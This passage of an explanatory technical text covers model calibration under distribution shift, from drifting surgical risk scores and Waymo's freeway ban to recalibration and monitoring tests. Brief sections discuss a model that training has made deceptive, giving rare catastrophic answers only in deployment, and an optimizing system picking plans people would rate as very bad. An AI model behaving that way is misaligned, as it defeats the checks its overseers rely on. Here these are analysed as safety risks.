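| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| DBpedia-14, sorting texts by topic | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| MobileActions, choosing an action on a phone | 90% | 90% | 88% |

The MMLU-Pro experiment used 2,500 questions to set the cutoff and 8,000 to test it, so sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, much too small to explain the average loss of 26 points. On MobileActions, the average loss was zero, and the two-point loss in the worst case may be partly chance, because it is the worst of eleven combinations for each model.

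The large losses on MMLU-Pro make sense because a low temperature shifts probability from the model's other answers to its top one. If the right answer is ranked second or third, it can then fall below a cutoff that was set at a higher temperature. This happens less often on tasks where the top answer is usually right. Using other settings can also raise the share, as on DBpedia-14, where it rose for one model from 91% to 95% on average.

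Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause such failures, but their averages don't establish this for quantization because they always include cutoffs set at other temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, the average was 65% across all three levels of quantization in deployment and 64% with 4-bit weights alone, which suggests that most of the effect came from temperature.

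Further training changes the model too. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that ECE was lowest early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A calibration measurement therefore applies only to the model version and settings tested. Unlike most shifts, this one is easy to avoid by testing the exact version and settings that will be used.

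### Slow drift over ten years of heart surgery

Most of these experiments compare two fixed data sets, but in medicine a shift can build up gradually. For EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model from the first section, the gap between the average predicted risk of death and the actual death rate grew by about a third of a percentage point per year over ten years of data.

The number of patients observed affects whether anyone would notice this drift in time. Great Britain and Ireland together had roughly 30,000 operations a year in these data, enough to estimate a death rate of 4% to within about 0.2 points. One year of average drift is larger than that margin. A hospital with 500 operations a year can estimate its death rate only to within about 1.8 points, and steady drift would take more than five years to exceed that. The shift gap eventually becomes much larger than the estimation gap, but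 a hospital that looks only at its own results one year at a time could miss it for years.

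## Inputs outside the known operating envelope

Suppose one hospital develops a model on adults only, and another hospital uses it for children as well. The source population includes no children, so the density ratio is undefined for them and there are no source cases to reweight. Even unlimited source data wouldn't help, because all of it would come from adults. Any limit on the model's error for children has to be based on other data or assumptions.

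Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, pair each deployment input with source inputs that are mostly close to it. They bound the deployment error by the source error plus two terms, one for the distance between the paired inputs and one for the difference between their outcomes. The bound holds even if the two sets of inputs don't overlap, provided that the model's output and the loss change only gradually. But the second term depends on deployment outcomes, so a hospital with no outcome labels for children can't calculate it.

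### Why the average hides the failure

Suppose a fraction r of deployment cases is of the new kind and the rest match the source. At each score, the signed error in deployment is a weighted average of the signed errors for familiar and new cases. The absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values, so for population ECE

deployment ECE ≤ (1 − r) × source ECE + r × ECE on the new cases.

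The ECE on the new cases is at most 1, so the average rises by at most r. This is half the increase that the total variation bound allows, because the remaining cases are known to match the source.

When few inputs fall outside the envelope, the overall ECE can stay low even if the model is badly miscalibrated on them. Suppose children make up r = 2% of a hospital's patients, and a model with a source ECE of 0.01 gives every child a 0.98 probability of being healthy when all of them are ill. The ECE on the children is 0.98, but the ECE over all patients is at most 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0294. A hospital that tolerates an ECE of 0.03 would accept this model and, if it sees 100,000 patients, miss 2,000 ill children.

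ECE can improve in deployment even when the model fails on a new group of patients. Suppose the model gives every patient a 0.95 probability of being healthy, and 96.9% of source patients, all adults, are healthy. The source ECE is 0.019. If 2% of deployment patients are children and all of them are ill, the overall share of healthy patients is 0.98 × 0.969, or about 0.95. The deployment ECE is then close to zero, because the model's overconfidence about children offsets its underconfidence about adults.

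A separate check on children would reveal the problem immediately. The difficulty is knowing which groups to check.

### Stating where a system works

Engineers of automated vehicles handle this by writing down an operational design domain, the conditions they designed the system to drive in. It can cover the area, types of road, speed, weather and time of day. A map on file with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows the domain of Waymo's driverless taxis in Northern California, with a lighter shade marking the part that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added on November 21, 2025.

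A map can't show everything that matters, and some of the boundaries change. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave. A street can therefore stop being part of the operating domain within hours.

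ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken but the design can't cope with the situation. It classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If a scenario is known to be unsafe, the developers can improve the system or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. "Unknown unsafe" scenarios are harder to address because developers can't list the ones they haven't found, though they search for them with test drives, simulations and analysis.

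Some of these scenarios lie within the stated domain. A domain with ten conditions at five levels each has almost ten million combinations, and no test program covers them all. The domain's list of conditions may also omit one that matters, such as how a road crew arranges its cones. The stated domain is therefore only a guess at the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has been shown to work as measured.

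### Estimating the share of cases nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often new types of scenario will turn up, even though they can't say what those types are. Suppose someone sorts 10,000 driving records by type of scenario and finds 150 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new type is

types seen exactly once / number of records = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%.

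Of the 10,000 records, 150 are the only one of their type, so a record picked at random has a 1.5% chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. If all the records and the next case come independently from the same source, the next case is in the same position as the record picked at random, so its chance of being a new type is also about 1.5%.

The standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice and n is the number of records. If 60 types occurred twice, it is √270/10,000, or 0.16 percentage points, so the estimate is quite precise. About 1,500 of the next 100,000 cases would be of types missing from the records. By the bound above, those types can raise the population ECE at the source by at most about 0.015 above its value for the known types alone.

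The share of inputs that counts as new depends on how finely the analyst divides them into types. The records may include hundreds of construction zones but none at night in heavy rain with a police car in the left lane. If the types are fine enough, every record is unique and the estimate is 100%. The types need to be coarse enough to recur but fine enough that the system performs about equally well on all inputs of the same type, and checking the second condition requires outcome data. The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the missing types are.

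Most importantly, it holds only while the source stays the same. If a company collected all its records on city streets and then opens a freeway service, the chance that the next case is new could be close to 100%, and the old records would not show this.

### Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, which puts the underlying rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

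The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* cautions that such comparisons take laborious adjustments because driverless cars and human drivers have different reporting rules.

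On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

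The ban is consistent with the crash record because a rare failure would have little effect on that record. In a made-up example, a car meets a difficult closure once every 100,000 miles, and one in a hundred of these encounters ends in an injury crash. That would add about 27 crashes over 271 million miles and raise the rate from 0.67 to 0.77, still 80% below the human benchmark. But a 1% chance of an injury crash at each encounter would be a good reason to keep the cars away from these closures.

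The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the 82% doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on them. Snow is a clearer case of missing inputs. Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so even 271 million miles of driving put no limit on the crash rate in snow.

Construction closures, however, were already a known hazard. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions, changes to the cars and a pause in freeway rides until late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted again because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite those measures. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario had moved from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and the attempt to make it safe had failed. The case is therefore better evidence that fixes need testing in the situations they are meant for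 than that such situations can't be foreseen.

The record is also not direct evidence about calibration, because it counts crashes and contains no predicted probabilities. The cars may have entered the closure because their software gave a high probability that the lane was open, which would be a calibration failure, or because it gave a low probability and handled the uncertainty badly, which would not.

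Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. Before each release, Waymo argues in a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough, and it uses the crash data only as a check afterward.

### Whether uncertainty rises away from the training data

Unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if models became less confident about them, because operators could then send cases below a confidence threshold to a person. Low calibration error on data from the original source doesn't guarantee that confidence will drop on unfamiliar inputs, and tests on small neural networks have been discouraging.

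Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. They checked whether patients unlike those in training got higher uncertainty, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance. The methods included ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling. (Temperature scaling can't help with this task for yes-or-no outcomes, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.)

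One test multiplied a randomly chosen feature by 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. For most methods, the AUC fell as the factor grew and ended up far below 0.5, meaning the models were more confident about the altered records than about real ones. Another test left groups such as newborns, epilepsy patients or elective admissions out of training. The methods detected only the newborns, whose records differed from the rest in the most features.

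Leaving a group out of the training data isn't always harmful. If epilepsy patients have the same risk as other patients with the same measurements, a model trained without them may still predict their risk accurately. A confident prediction is harder to justify when it is based on a blood pressure reading a thousand times too high.

A model can become almost certain of its prediction when an input is far outside the range of its training data. If a feature in a logistic regression has a weight of 0.5 and a typical value of 1, it adds 0.5 to the score. Multiplying the feature by 100 makes it add 50, and the predicted probability becomes indistinguishable from 1. Common neural networks behave similarly because they become linear functions of the input far enough from the data. An ensemble doesn't necessarily help, since its members may all become certain of the same answer.

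Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested this on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each case was a point on a plane, and the probability of the second class depended only on the distance from the center. Most points lay within about 30 of the center, where all six methods were fairly well calibrated. The researchers then asked for predictions at distances between 700 and 1,000.

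The four deep learning methods mostly gave the second class a probability near 1, with an uncertainty near 0. More training data didn't change this. A search over network sizes and training settings found some networks that made less extreme predictions, but they performed badly on ordinary data. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that falls back on a default where it has no nearby data, gave a probability of about 0.5 and a high uncertainty.

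At these distances, the second class is almost certain under the formula behind one of the two data sets and almost impossible under the formula behind the other. The networks were therefore confidently right in one case and confidently wrong in the other.

The Gaussian process wasn't calibrated there either. If the true frequency is 0 or 1, a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5. Grefsrud and colleagues argue that predictions should nevertheless lean toward a default where data are scarce. With S events among N similar cases, a simple estimate that does this is

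(S + c) / (N + 2c),

where c sets how strongly it leans toward 0.5. With c = 1, a single case in which the event happened gives 2/3, whereas c = 0 gives certainty. With 100 events among 1,000 cases, the estimate is 0.101, so the default hardly matters. With no cases at all, it is 0.5, which is useful only as a warning that there is no evidence.

Neither study tested today's large pretrained models, and Grefsrud and colleagues used only two input features. The two studies show that a model can be well calibrated within its known operating envelope and still be unjustifiably confident outside it, but they don't show how often this happens.

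### Declining to answer

Density models estimate how common an input is and flag rare ones as unfamiliar, without using the classifier's confidence. In experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, two simple detectors of this general kind did best at recognizing patients from a different hospital database, although they too failed on most of the groups left out of training.

A good detector would limit how much unfamiliar inputs can add to calibration error. Suppose 2% of cases are of a new kind, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary cases. People then have to review 6.7% of all cases, and the new kind makes up only 0.2% of the rest. By the mixture bound, these missed cases can raise the ECE on the cases the model still handles by at most about 0.002, compared with 0.02 without the detector. But the developer can measure the detection rate only on kinds of unfamiliar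 input that someone has already collected, and the rate for other kinds could be anything.

In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner must respond to every input with either an answer within a set margin of the truth or "I don't know", and there is a limit on how often it may say "I don't know". Calibrated learning only requires the learner to correct systematic errors, so that its predictions are right on average. The model that gave every patient a 0.95 probability of being healthy was perfectly calibrated in deployment, but a KWIK learner would have had to say "I don't know" for the children until it had enough evidence about them.

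This stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions. Suppose a patient's risk is an exact linear function of 20 features, and the learner receives the true risk whenever it declines to answer. It then has to decline at most 20 times, because it can calculate the risk for any later patient whose record is a weighted combination of records on which it declined. Without any assumption about how risk depends on the record, it has to decline on every record it hasn't seen before. If the linear assumption is wrong for children, the learner may give confident but wrong answers for them.

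### When a search for high scores selects the inputs

In the examples so far, unfamiliar inputs turned up by chance, but they can also turn up because a system searches for inputs with high scores. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize for it, describes the result. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks whether an AI system could avoid the problem by representing its uncertainty about what people value.

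Demski thinks that calibration largely solves regressional Goodhart, in which a system that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If options with estimates above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will lower those estimates, but only after it has seen such cases. Extremal Goodhart, in which very high scores occur mainly under unusual conditions, remains a concern because the learner has rarely or never encountered those conditions.

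A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. A system chooses among 1,000 plans, of which 20 are unfamiliar. The true values of both familiar and unfamiliar plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the estimates are much less accurate for the unfamiliar plans.

| | 980 familiar plans | 20 unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimation error | 0.1 | 3 |
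| Highest estimate, on average | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| True value of that plan, on average | 3.2 | 0.6 |

If the system always takes the plan with the highest estimate, it chooses an unfamiliar one about 96% of the time, although only 2% of the available plans are unfamiliar. The mixture bound limits the damage to r, the share of unfamiliar cases among those the system acts on, so r is about 96% here, not 2%.

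Dividing the estimates of unfamiliar plans by ten would fix the problem, since the system would then rank familiar ones higher. But only about one plan in 1,600 has an estimate as high as 5.9. If a system learned from the outcomes of 500 randomly chosen plans, there would be a 73% chance that none of them had an estimate that high.

One commenter on Demski's post replies that a well-calibrated system should treat an unfamiliar plan as about average for its kind until it has strong evidence otherwise. That would produce the right correction in this example, but it requires the system to recognize which plans are unfamiliar, and the networks tested by Ulmer and by Grefsrud often failed to do that.

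The same commenter argues that the system would ask people before acting on a strange plan, because asking is very useful when plausible theories of what people want rate the plan differently. Demski accepts this for moderately capable systems but expects it to fail under strong optimization. At some point, another question is no longer worth asking, or people's answers can't separate the remaining theories. The system then maximizes the average over those theories, so it can choose a plan that one of them rates as very bad. If nine of ten equally likely theories give a plan a value of 10 and the last gives it −50, the average is 4, which is higher than that of a familiar plan that all ten value at 3.

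Another commenter thinks such losses would be limited if the true values are among the theories and the system knows that losing any one important thing is very bad. Demski agrees that such extra information helps, but doubts that a system could ever have a theory that is exactly right. He also mentions multiplying the theories' scores instead of averaging them, so that the system never chooses a plan that scores zero on even one theory, though he expects this to have its own problems.

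Quantilization limits the optimization itself by picking a plan at random from, say, the top 10% of a base distribution of mostly familiar plans, instead of taking the plan with the highest estimate. If unfamiliar plans make up 2% of the base, they can make up at most 20% of the top tenth. In the example they make up about 7%, and the average true value of the chosen plan is 1.7, compared with 0.7 for a system that takes the highest estimate. However, the system gives up the best familiar plan, which is worth 3.2. Quantilization also depends on a well-chosen base distribution and protects only against shifts caused by the system's own choices.

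### Keeping training and use identically distributed

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed avoiding the shift between training and deployment. Developers would draw questions at random from those the model will face, have people answer them, and train the model on the answers. The model then never has to extrapolate to a new distribution, because people use their own judgment to answer the unfamiliar questions. The model will learn any mistakes they make, but its average performance in training carries over to deployment.

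Good average performance doesn't rule out rare catastrophic answers. Suppose developers train a model on N answers and then use it on 10N more questions from the same pool. If the model gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) on each question, it has about a 90% chance of giving none in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. This can happen even if the model can't detect whether it is in training. The rule of three addresses the same problem, which arises whether the rare answers come from chance or from a model that training has made deceptive.

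Christiano accepts this objection and expects the distribution to change between training and deployment in practice. In his view, the proposal reduces the problem to one of robustness, which developers might address with something like adversarial training, where they search for inputs that make the model fail and train on them. Without the proposal, they might not know which answers to unfamiliar questions count as failures.

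## Checking and restoring calibration after deployment

Only outcomes from deployment can show whether a model is still calibrated there, so its users need a routine for collecting them. A hospital that acts on a model's risk scores could proceed as follows:

1. Draw deployed cases at random and find out their true outcomes.
2. In each range of scores that drives a decision, compare the observed frequency with the average prediction.
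3. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
4. If it is, recalibrate the model on the new labels, or withdraw it if its scores no longer rank patients well.
5. Repeat for as long as the model is in use.

The hospital has to randomly choose which cases to label, because cases found through complaints or incident reports are mostly ones where the model did badly. It can label a larger share of the cases in the ranges that matter, but it should also label a few from every other range, because a change there could otherwise go unnoticed.

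### How many cases to label

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the true frequency at a score of 0.8 has fallen to some lower value q. It tests at 5% significance, so it falsely flags a calibrated model 5% of the time, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of labeled cases it needs at that score is about

n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (0.8 − q)².

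| True frequency at score 0.8 | Labeled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 530 |
| 0.78 | 3,200 |

If the model is calibrated, 140 cases scored near 0.8 should include about 112 events, and the hospital would flag a count below 103 or above 121. A fall in the event rate from 0.80 to 0.78 is a fifth as large as a fall to 0.70, but detecting it takes about 23 times as many cases, or 3,200. If only 5% of patients score near 0.8, the hospital needs 2,800 patients to find 140 such cases and 64,000 to find 3,200. At 10,000 patients a year, finding 3,200 cases would take more than six years, so it makes sense to test only for changes large enough to affect a decision.

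A test of the average of Y − f(X) can use every labeled case, whatever its score. If the variance v of the outcome given the prediction is 0.16, detecting an average error of two percentage points takes about 3,100 cases. However, this test misses errors that cancel between high and low scores.

### Late, missing and disputed labels

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 discharged patients a 0.2 probability of returning to the hospital within 30 days, and 200 of them do return in that time. After the first ten days, only 100 have returned. If the hospital counts everyone else as not returning, the observed frequency is 0.10 and the model seems to overstate the risk. If it counts only patients whose outcome is already certain, the frequency is 1, because those are the 100 who have returned.

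The sign of this problem is that the frequency for one month's patients keeps changing. The hospital can avoid it by grouping patients by discharge date and waiting until 30 days after the group's last discharge. But then a model that fails today will be in use for at least a month before the labels show the failure. For a model that predicts whether people repay long loans, the delay could be years.

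Some labels are never observed. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 0.7 probability of repaying, and 70% of them would repay. Loan officers approve the half that looks more reliable, and 85% of those applicants repay, but only 55% of the rest would have. The model then appears to understate repayment by 15 percentage points, although it is calibrated across all 1,000 applicants. The lender can find where labels are missing by comparing the number of labels in each score range with the number of applicants.

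To fix this, the lender could approve a random 10% of the applicants whom the officers reject and count each of them ten times. On average, 27.5 of these 50 people would repay, so the estimate becomes (425 + 275)/1,000 = 0.70. The lender has to accept some extra defaults to get this information. It also has to do the same for applicants below any automatic cutoff, or it will have no labels for them.

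Decisions based on the model's scores can also change the outcomes. If doctors treat every patient with a score above 0.5 and the treatment works, fewer of these patients fall ill and their scores seem too high. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the scores, and doctors might then stop treating patients who need treatment. To check whether the scores match the risk without treatment, the hospital needs data on comparable untreated patients.

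Finally, people may disagree about the right label. If 60% of radiologists would call a scan abnormal, a large panel's majority vote would almost always be "abnormal", so using that vote as the label replaces 60% with nearly 100%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models recalibrated on majority votes remain too confident relative to the spread of human opinion. For one language model, the Brier score against that spread (lower is better) was 0.318 when the temperature was fitted to majority votes and 0.265 when it was fitted to the full spread of answers. If the spread of opinion matters for the decision, the hospital should collect several labels per case and keep them all.

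### Repeated tests and short windows

A hospital that tests a fresh sample every week at 5% significance has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. The next sample usually doesn't confirm a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the hospital can divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but it then needs about 290 cases instead of 140 to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in a single week.

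Another is a test that remains valid however often the hospital looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop. For a score of 0.8 and a suspected fall to 0.7, it works like this:

1. Start with a value of 1.
2. After each labeled case, multiply the value by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 if the event happened and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 if it did not.
3. Raise an alarm if the value ever reaches 20.

If the model is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the value behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 in such a game is at most 1/20, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the hospital checks after every case for years. If the true frequency is 0.7 from the start, the alarm comes after about 110 cases on average.

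The test has to be designed for the change the hospital cares about. With these multipliers, a fall to 0.78 would probably never trigger an alarm. With multipliers designed for 0.78, the test would detect the fall after about 2,500 cases on average.

A long period of good calibration also slows the test. After 500 cases from a calibrated model, the test's value is typically a few millionths, and a sudden fall to 0.7 would take more than 500 further cases to detect. The hospital can prevent this by resetting the value to 1 whenever it drops below 1. It then gives up the lifetime limit of 5%, but with an alarm threshold of 10,000, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 cases apart. With this threshold and resetting, detecting a fall to 0.7 takes about 300 cases.

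Short windows cause a different problem because they contain few cases. With 50 labeled cases a month at a score of 0.8, the monthly frequency has a standard deviation of 0.057, so 0.72 and 0.87 are both ordinary results if the score is still calibrated. A test on one month's data would miss a fall to 0.7 more than half the time. Over several months, noise scatters the frequency in both directions with a standard deviation of about √(0.16/n), where n is the number of cases per month, while drift keeps moving it in the same direction.

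Longer windows reduce the noise but react more slowly. If the frequency falls by one point a month, the average over the past 12 months understates the current error by about six points. A hospital can use both, with a short window for sudden failures and a long one for gradual drift.

### When recalibration is enough

The usual recalibration methods keep the order of the scores, or merge neighboring scores, so they can't repair a model that ranks deployment cases badly. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) show both situations. They trained classifiers to recognize five emotions in one of three English text collections (Reddit comments, movie subtitles and social media posts) and applied them to the other two.

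One classifier flagged 71% of posts as fearful and another flagged only 8% of the same posts, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Recalibration can fix much of a disagreement like that. For surprise, the correlation between two classifiers' rankings was as low as 0.33, which recalibration can't fix. In 22 of the 30 combinations of emotion, source and target, the transferred classifier lost at least half of the discrimination that a classifier trained on the target collection achieved. In such cases, withdrawing or retraining the model would be better than recalibrating it.

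Even so, miscalibration accounted for most of the extra error. The table gives the average Brier score of the transferred classifiers minus that of classifiers trained on the target collection, after both received the same correction.

| Correction | Information from the target collection | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.112 |
| Base rate estimated without labels | Texts only | 0.122 |
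| Known change in base rate | Base rate only | 0.055 |
| Fitted intercept | Labeled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labeled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression (a rising step function) | Labeled texts | 0.023 |

Fitting an intercept, a single parameter that adds the same amount to the log odds of every prediction, removed about 72% of the excess error. The more flexible methods did only slightly better.

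The method without labels made calibration worse. It estimates a new base rate, corrects the scores for it, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This assumes that only the base rate differs between datasets (label shift), but the emotion datasets also differ in the kind of text and in how people labeled it.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested the same method under pure label shift, created by resampling test sets. The model was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. The method lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks where Jev was initially worst calibrated. On three other tasks, the effect was not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labeled data from before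 the shift lowered the error much more. So correcting the base rate without labels can help if label shift describes the change well, but it is risky when nobody has checked whether it does.

### How few labels can be enough

Refitting a single temperature takes few labels, but it can fix only confidence that is too extreme or too moderate overall. For yes-or-no outcomes, it leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged and moves all others either toward 0.5 or away from it, which is the wrong correction if the model overstates every risk.

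Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a medical model that outputs probabilities directly and had not been trained on the prediction tasks. Its average predicted risk of death in the hospital was 31%, but 2.6% of patients died. It still ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.926. Platt scaling, which fits an intercept as well as a slope, lowered the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03 with only 50 labeled patients. With 200, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.064 on the five yes-or-no tasks. For a six-way prediction of what happens to emergency patients, refitting only a temperature lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.08.

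The result with 50 labels is less impressive than it looks. At a death rate of 2.6%, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. A sample of 50 patients contains 1.3 deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. The 50 labels were enough to show that the predictions were far too high, but too few to show much about which patients have a risk of 2% and which have a risk of 20%.

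A rough formula shows what to expect. Fitting k parameters to n labeled cases leaves a typical error of about

√(k × v / n),

even if the fitted curve has the right shape. With v = 0.16 and one parameter, this is 5.7 points for 50 cases, 2.8 for 200 and 1.3 for 1,000. Fifty labels are therefore plenty to correct an error of 20 points, but using them on a model that is off by three points would probably make it worse. Öhman and Koufakou found that about 50 labeled texts worked almost as well as the full set of 2,810 when the target was movie subtitles. For emotions that are rare on Reddit, they needed more, because small samples often contained no examples.

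### Borrowing strength from the source and from other sites

If the change is a label shift, the hospital can learn the shape of the correction from plentiful source data and use the few deployment labels only to estimate the base rate. The two-stage method of Sun, Song and Hero applies histogram binning to source data and corrects the base rate by counting outcomes in a small labeled sample from deployment. With enough source data, it needs on the order of 1/ε deployment labels to reach an average squared distance of ε between the corrected predictions and the true frequencies, compared with 1/ε^1.5 for histogram binning on deployment data alone. For a typical error of five percentage points, ε is 0.0025, which gives 400 and 8,000 labels if we ignore constants.

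In a simulation, the base rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and there were 1,000 labeled source cases and 100 labeled deployment cases:

| Method | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Recalibration on source data only | 0.019 |
| Base-rate correction only | 0.026 |
| Histogram binning on deployment data only | 0.051 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0034 |

Histogram binning on deployment data did badly because 100 cases allow only four or five bins. The top bin then mixes nearly all the ill patients with at least as many healthy ones, so most of the loss comes from poor discrimination rather than miscalibration, which makes binning a weak competitor. Fitting a Platt curve to the 100 deployment labels would probably have done much better, because the curve has exactly the right shape in this simulation.

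Data from several sources can help with recalibration before any deployment labels exist. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a separate temperature for each source, then train a linear regression to predict the right temperature from the network's internal features of an image. Each new image gets its own temperature, even if it comes from a new source. On microscope images of cells, they used four experiments for calibration and 14 others for testing. One network's average ECE on those 14 was 26.2% without recalibration, 13.8% with one shared temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures.

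The gains were much smaller elsewhere. For the same network design, ECE fell from 5.7% to 4.6% on corrupted photographs and from 10.8% to 9.8% on pictures of landmarks. Some of the landmark test sets may have had only a few hundred images. With 20 bins and 300 images, noise alone can produce an ECE of up to about 10%, so the landmark results are weak evidence about either method. The approach also cannot detect when a new source differs from all the old ones.

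A network of clinics may have only a few labels from each. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study this kind of problem, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the score rises and that the scores have the same distribution at every clinic. With 300 clinics and 16 labels each, a clinic using only its own labels could estimate its correction only to within a squared error of order 0.16, which is too large to be useful. Pooling all 4,800 labels reduces the squared error to about 0.0035 for the shape that the clinics' corrections share. Each clinic then needs only a small adjustment of its own, which adds a squared error of at most about 1/16, or 0.06, if the adjustment is a constant.

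If the clinics differ little, skipping the individual adjustments is better. Li and Yang recommend making one decision for all clinics, using labels set aside from each. In their simulations, letting each clinic choose its own method raised the error to as much as 14.6 times that of the best single method, while a shared choice kept it within 1.4 times. These results concern the average over clinics, so one unusual clinic could still be badly calibrated.

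### Calibration on any sequence

All these methods assume that the next cases will resemble the ones the hospital has just labeled. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without this assumption. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability of rain while an opponent chooses whether it rains, and then both see the result. Even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, the forecaster can make the average calibration error approach zero as the number of days grows. The guarantee concerns frequencies in the sequence that occurs, so it needs no source distribution.

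The forecaster has to randomize. If its method is deterministic, the opponent can work out the forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and errors at the same forecast value all have the same sign, so the ECE is at least 0.5. Randomizing prevents this because the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing which forecast is drawn.

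A later proof by Sergiu Hart gives the idea:

1. Allow only forecasts that are multiples of 1/N, and treat the T days as a game in which the opponent tries to make the calibration error as large as possible.
2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who randomizes can guarantee the same result as one who learns the opponent's strategy before the game starts.
3. Knowing the strategy makes forecasting easy. Each day, the forecaster calculates the probability of rain given everything that has happened and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/N.
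4. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE. Chance adds at most about ½ × √(N/T), by the same reasoning as for noise in bins. So

average ECE ≤ about 1/(2N) + ½ × √(N/T).

With N close to the cube root of T, the number of forecasts, the limit shrinks like T^(−1/3), to about 0.10 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) reports that in early 2024 the known lower limit on what any forecaster can guarantee was of order T^(−0.472), so the best possible rate was still unknown.

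Qiao and Zheng instead study the distance from calibration, measured in hindsight over the whole sequence of T predictions. They prove that a forecaster can keep this distance to order T^(−1/2) against any opponent, and that no forecaster can guarantee better than order T^(−2/3).

These guarantees leave out much of what a hospital needs:

- **The next short stretch.** If it rains every day for six months and then stays dry for six months, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over the year but off by 0.5 every day. Similarly, an average ECE of 0.01 over a million cases is compatible with 10,000 consecutive cases in which every forecast is completely wrong.
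- **Rare cases.** The average error still hides failures in small groups. Stronger versions of the theorem guarantee calibration within chosen subsets of the sequence, but someone has to specify the subsets.
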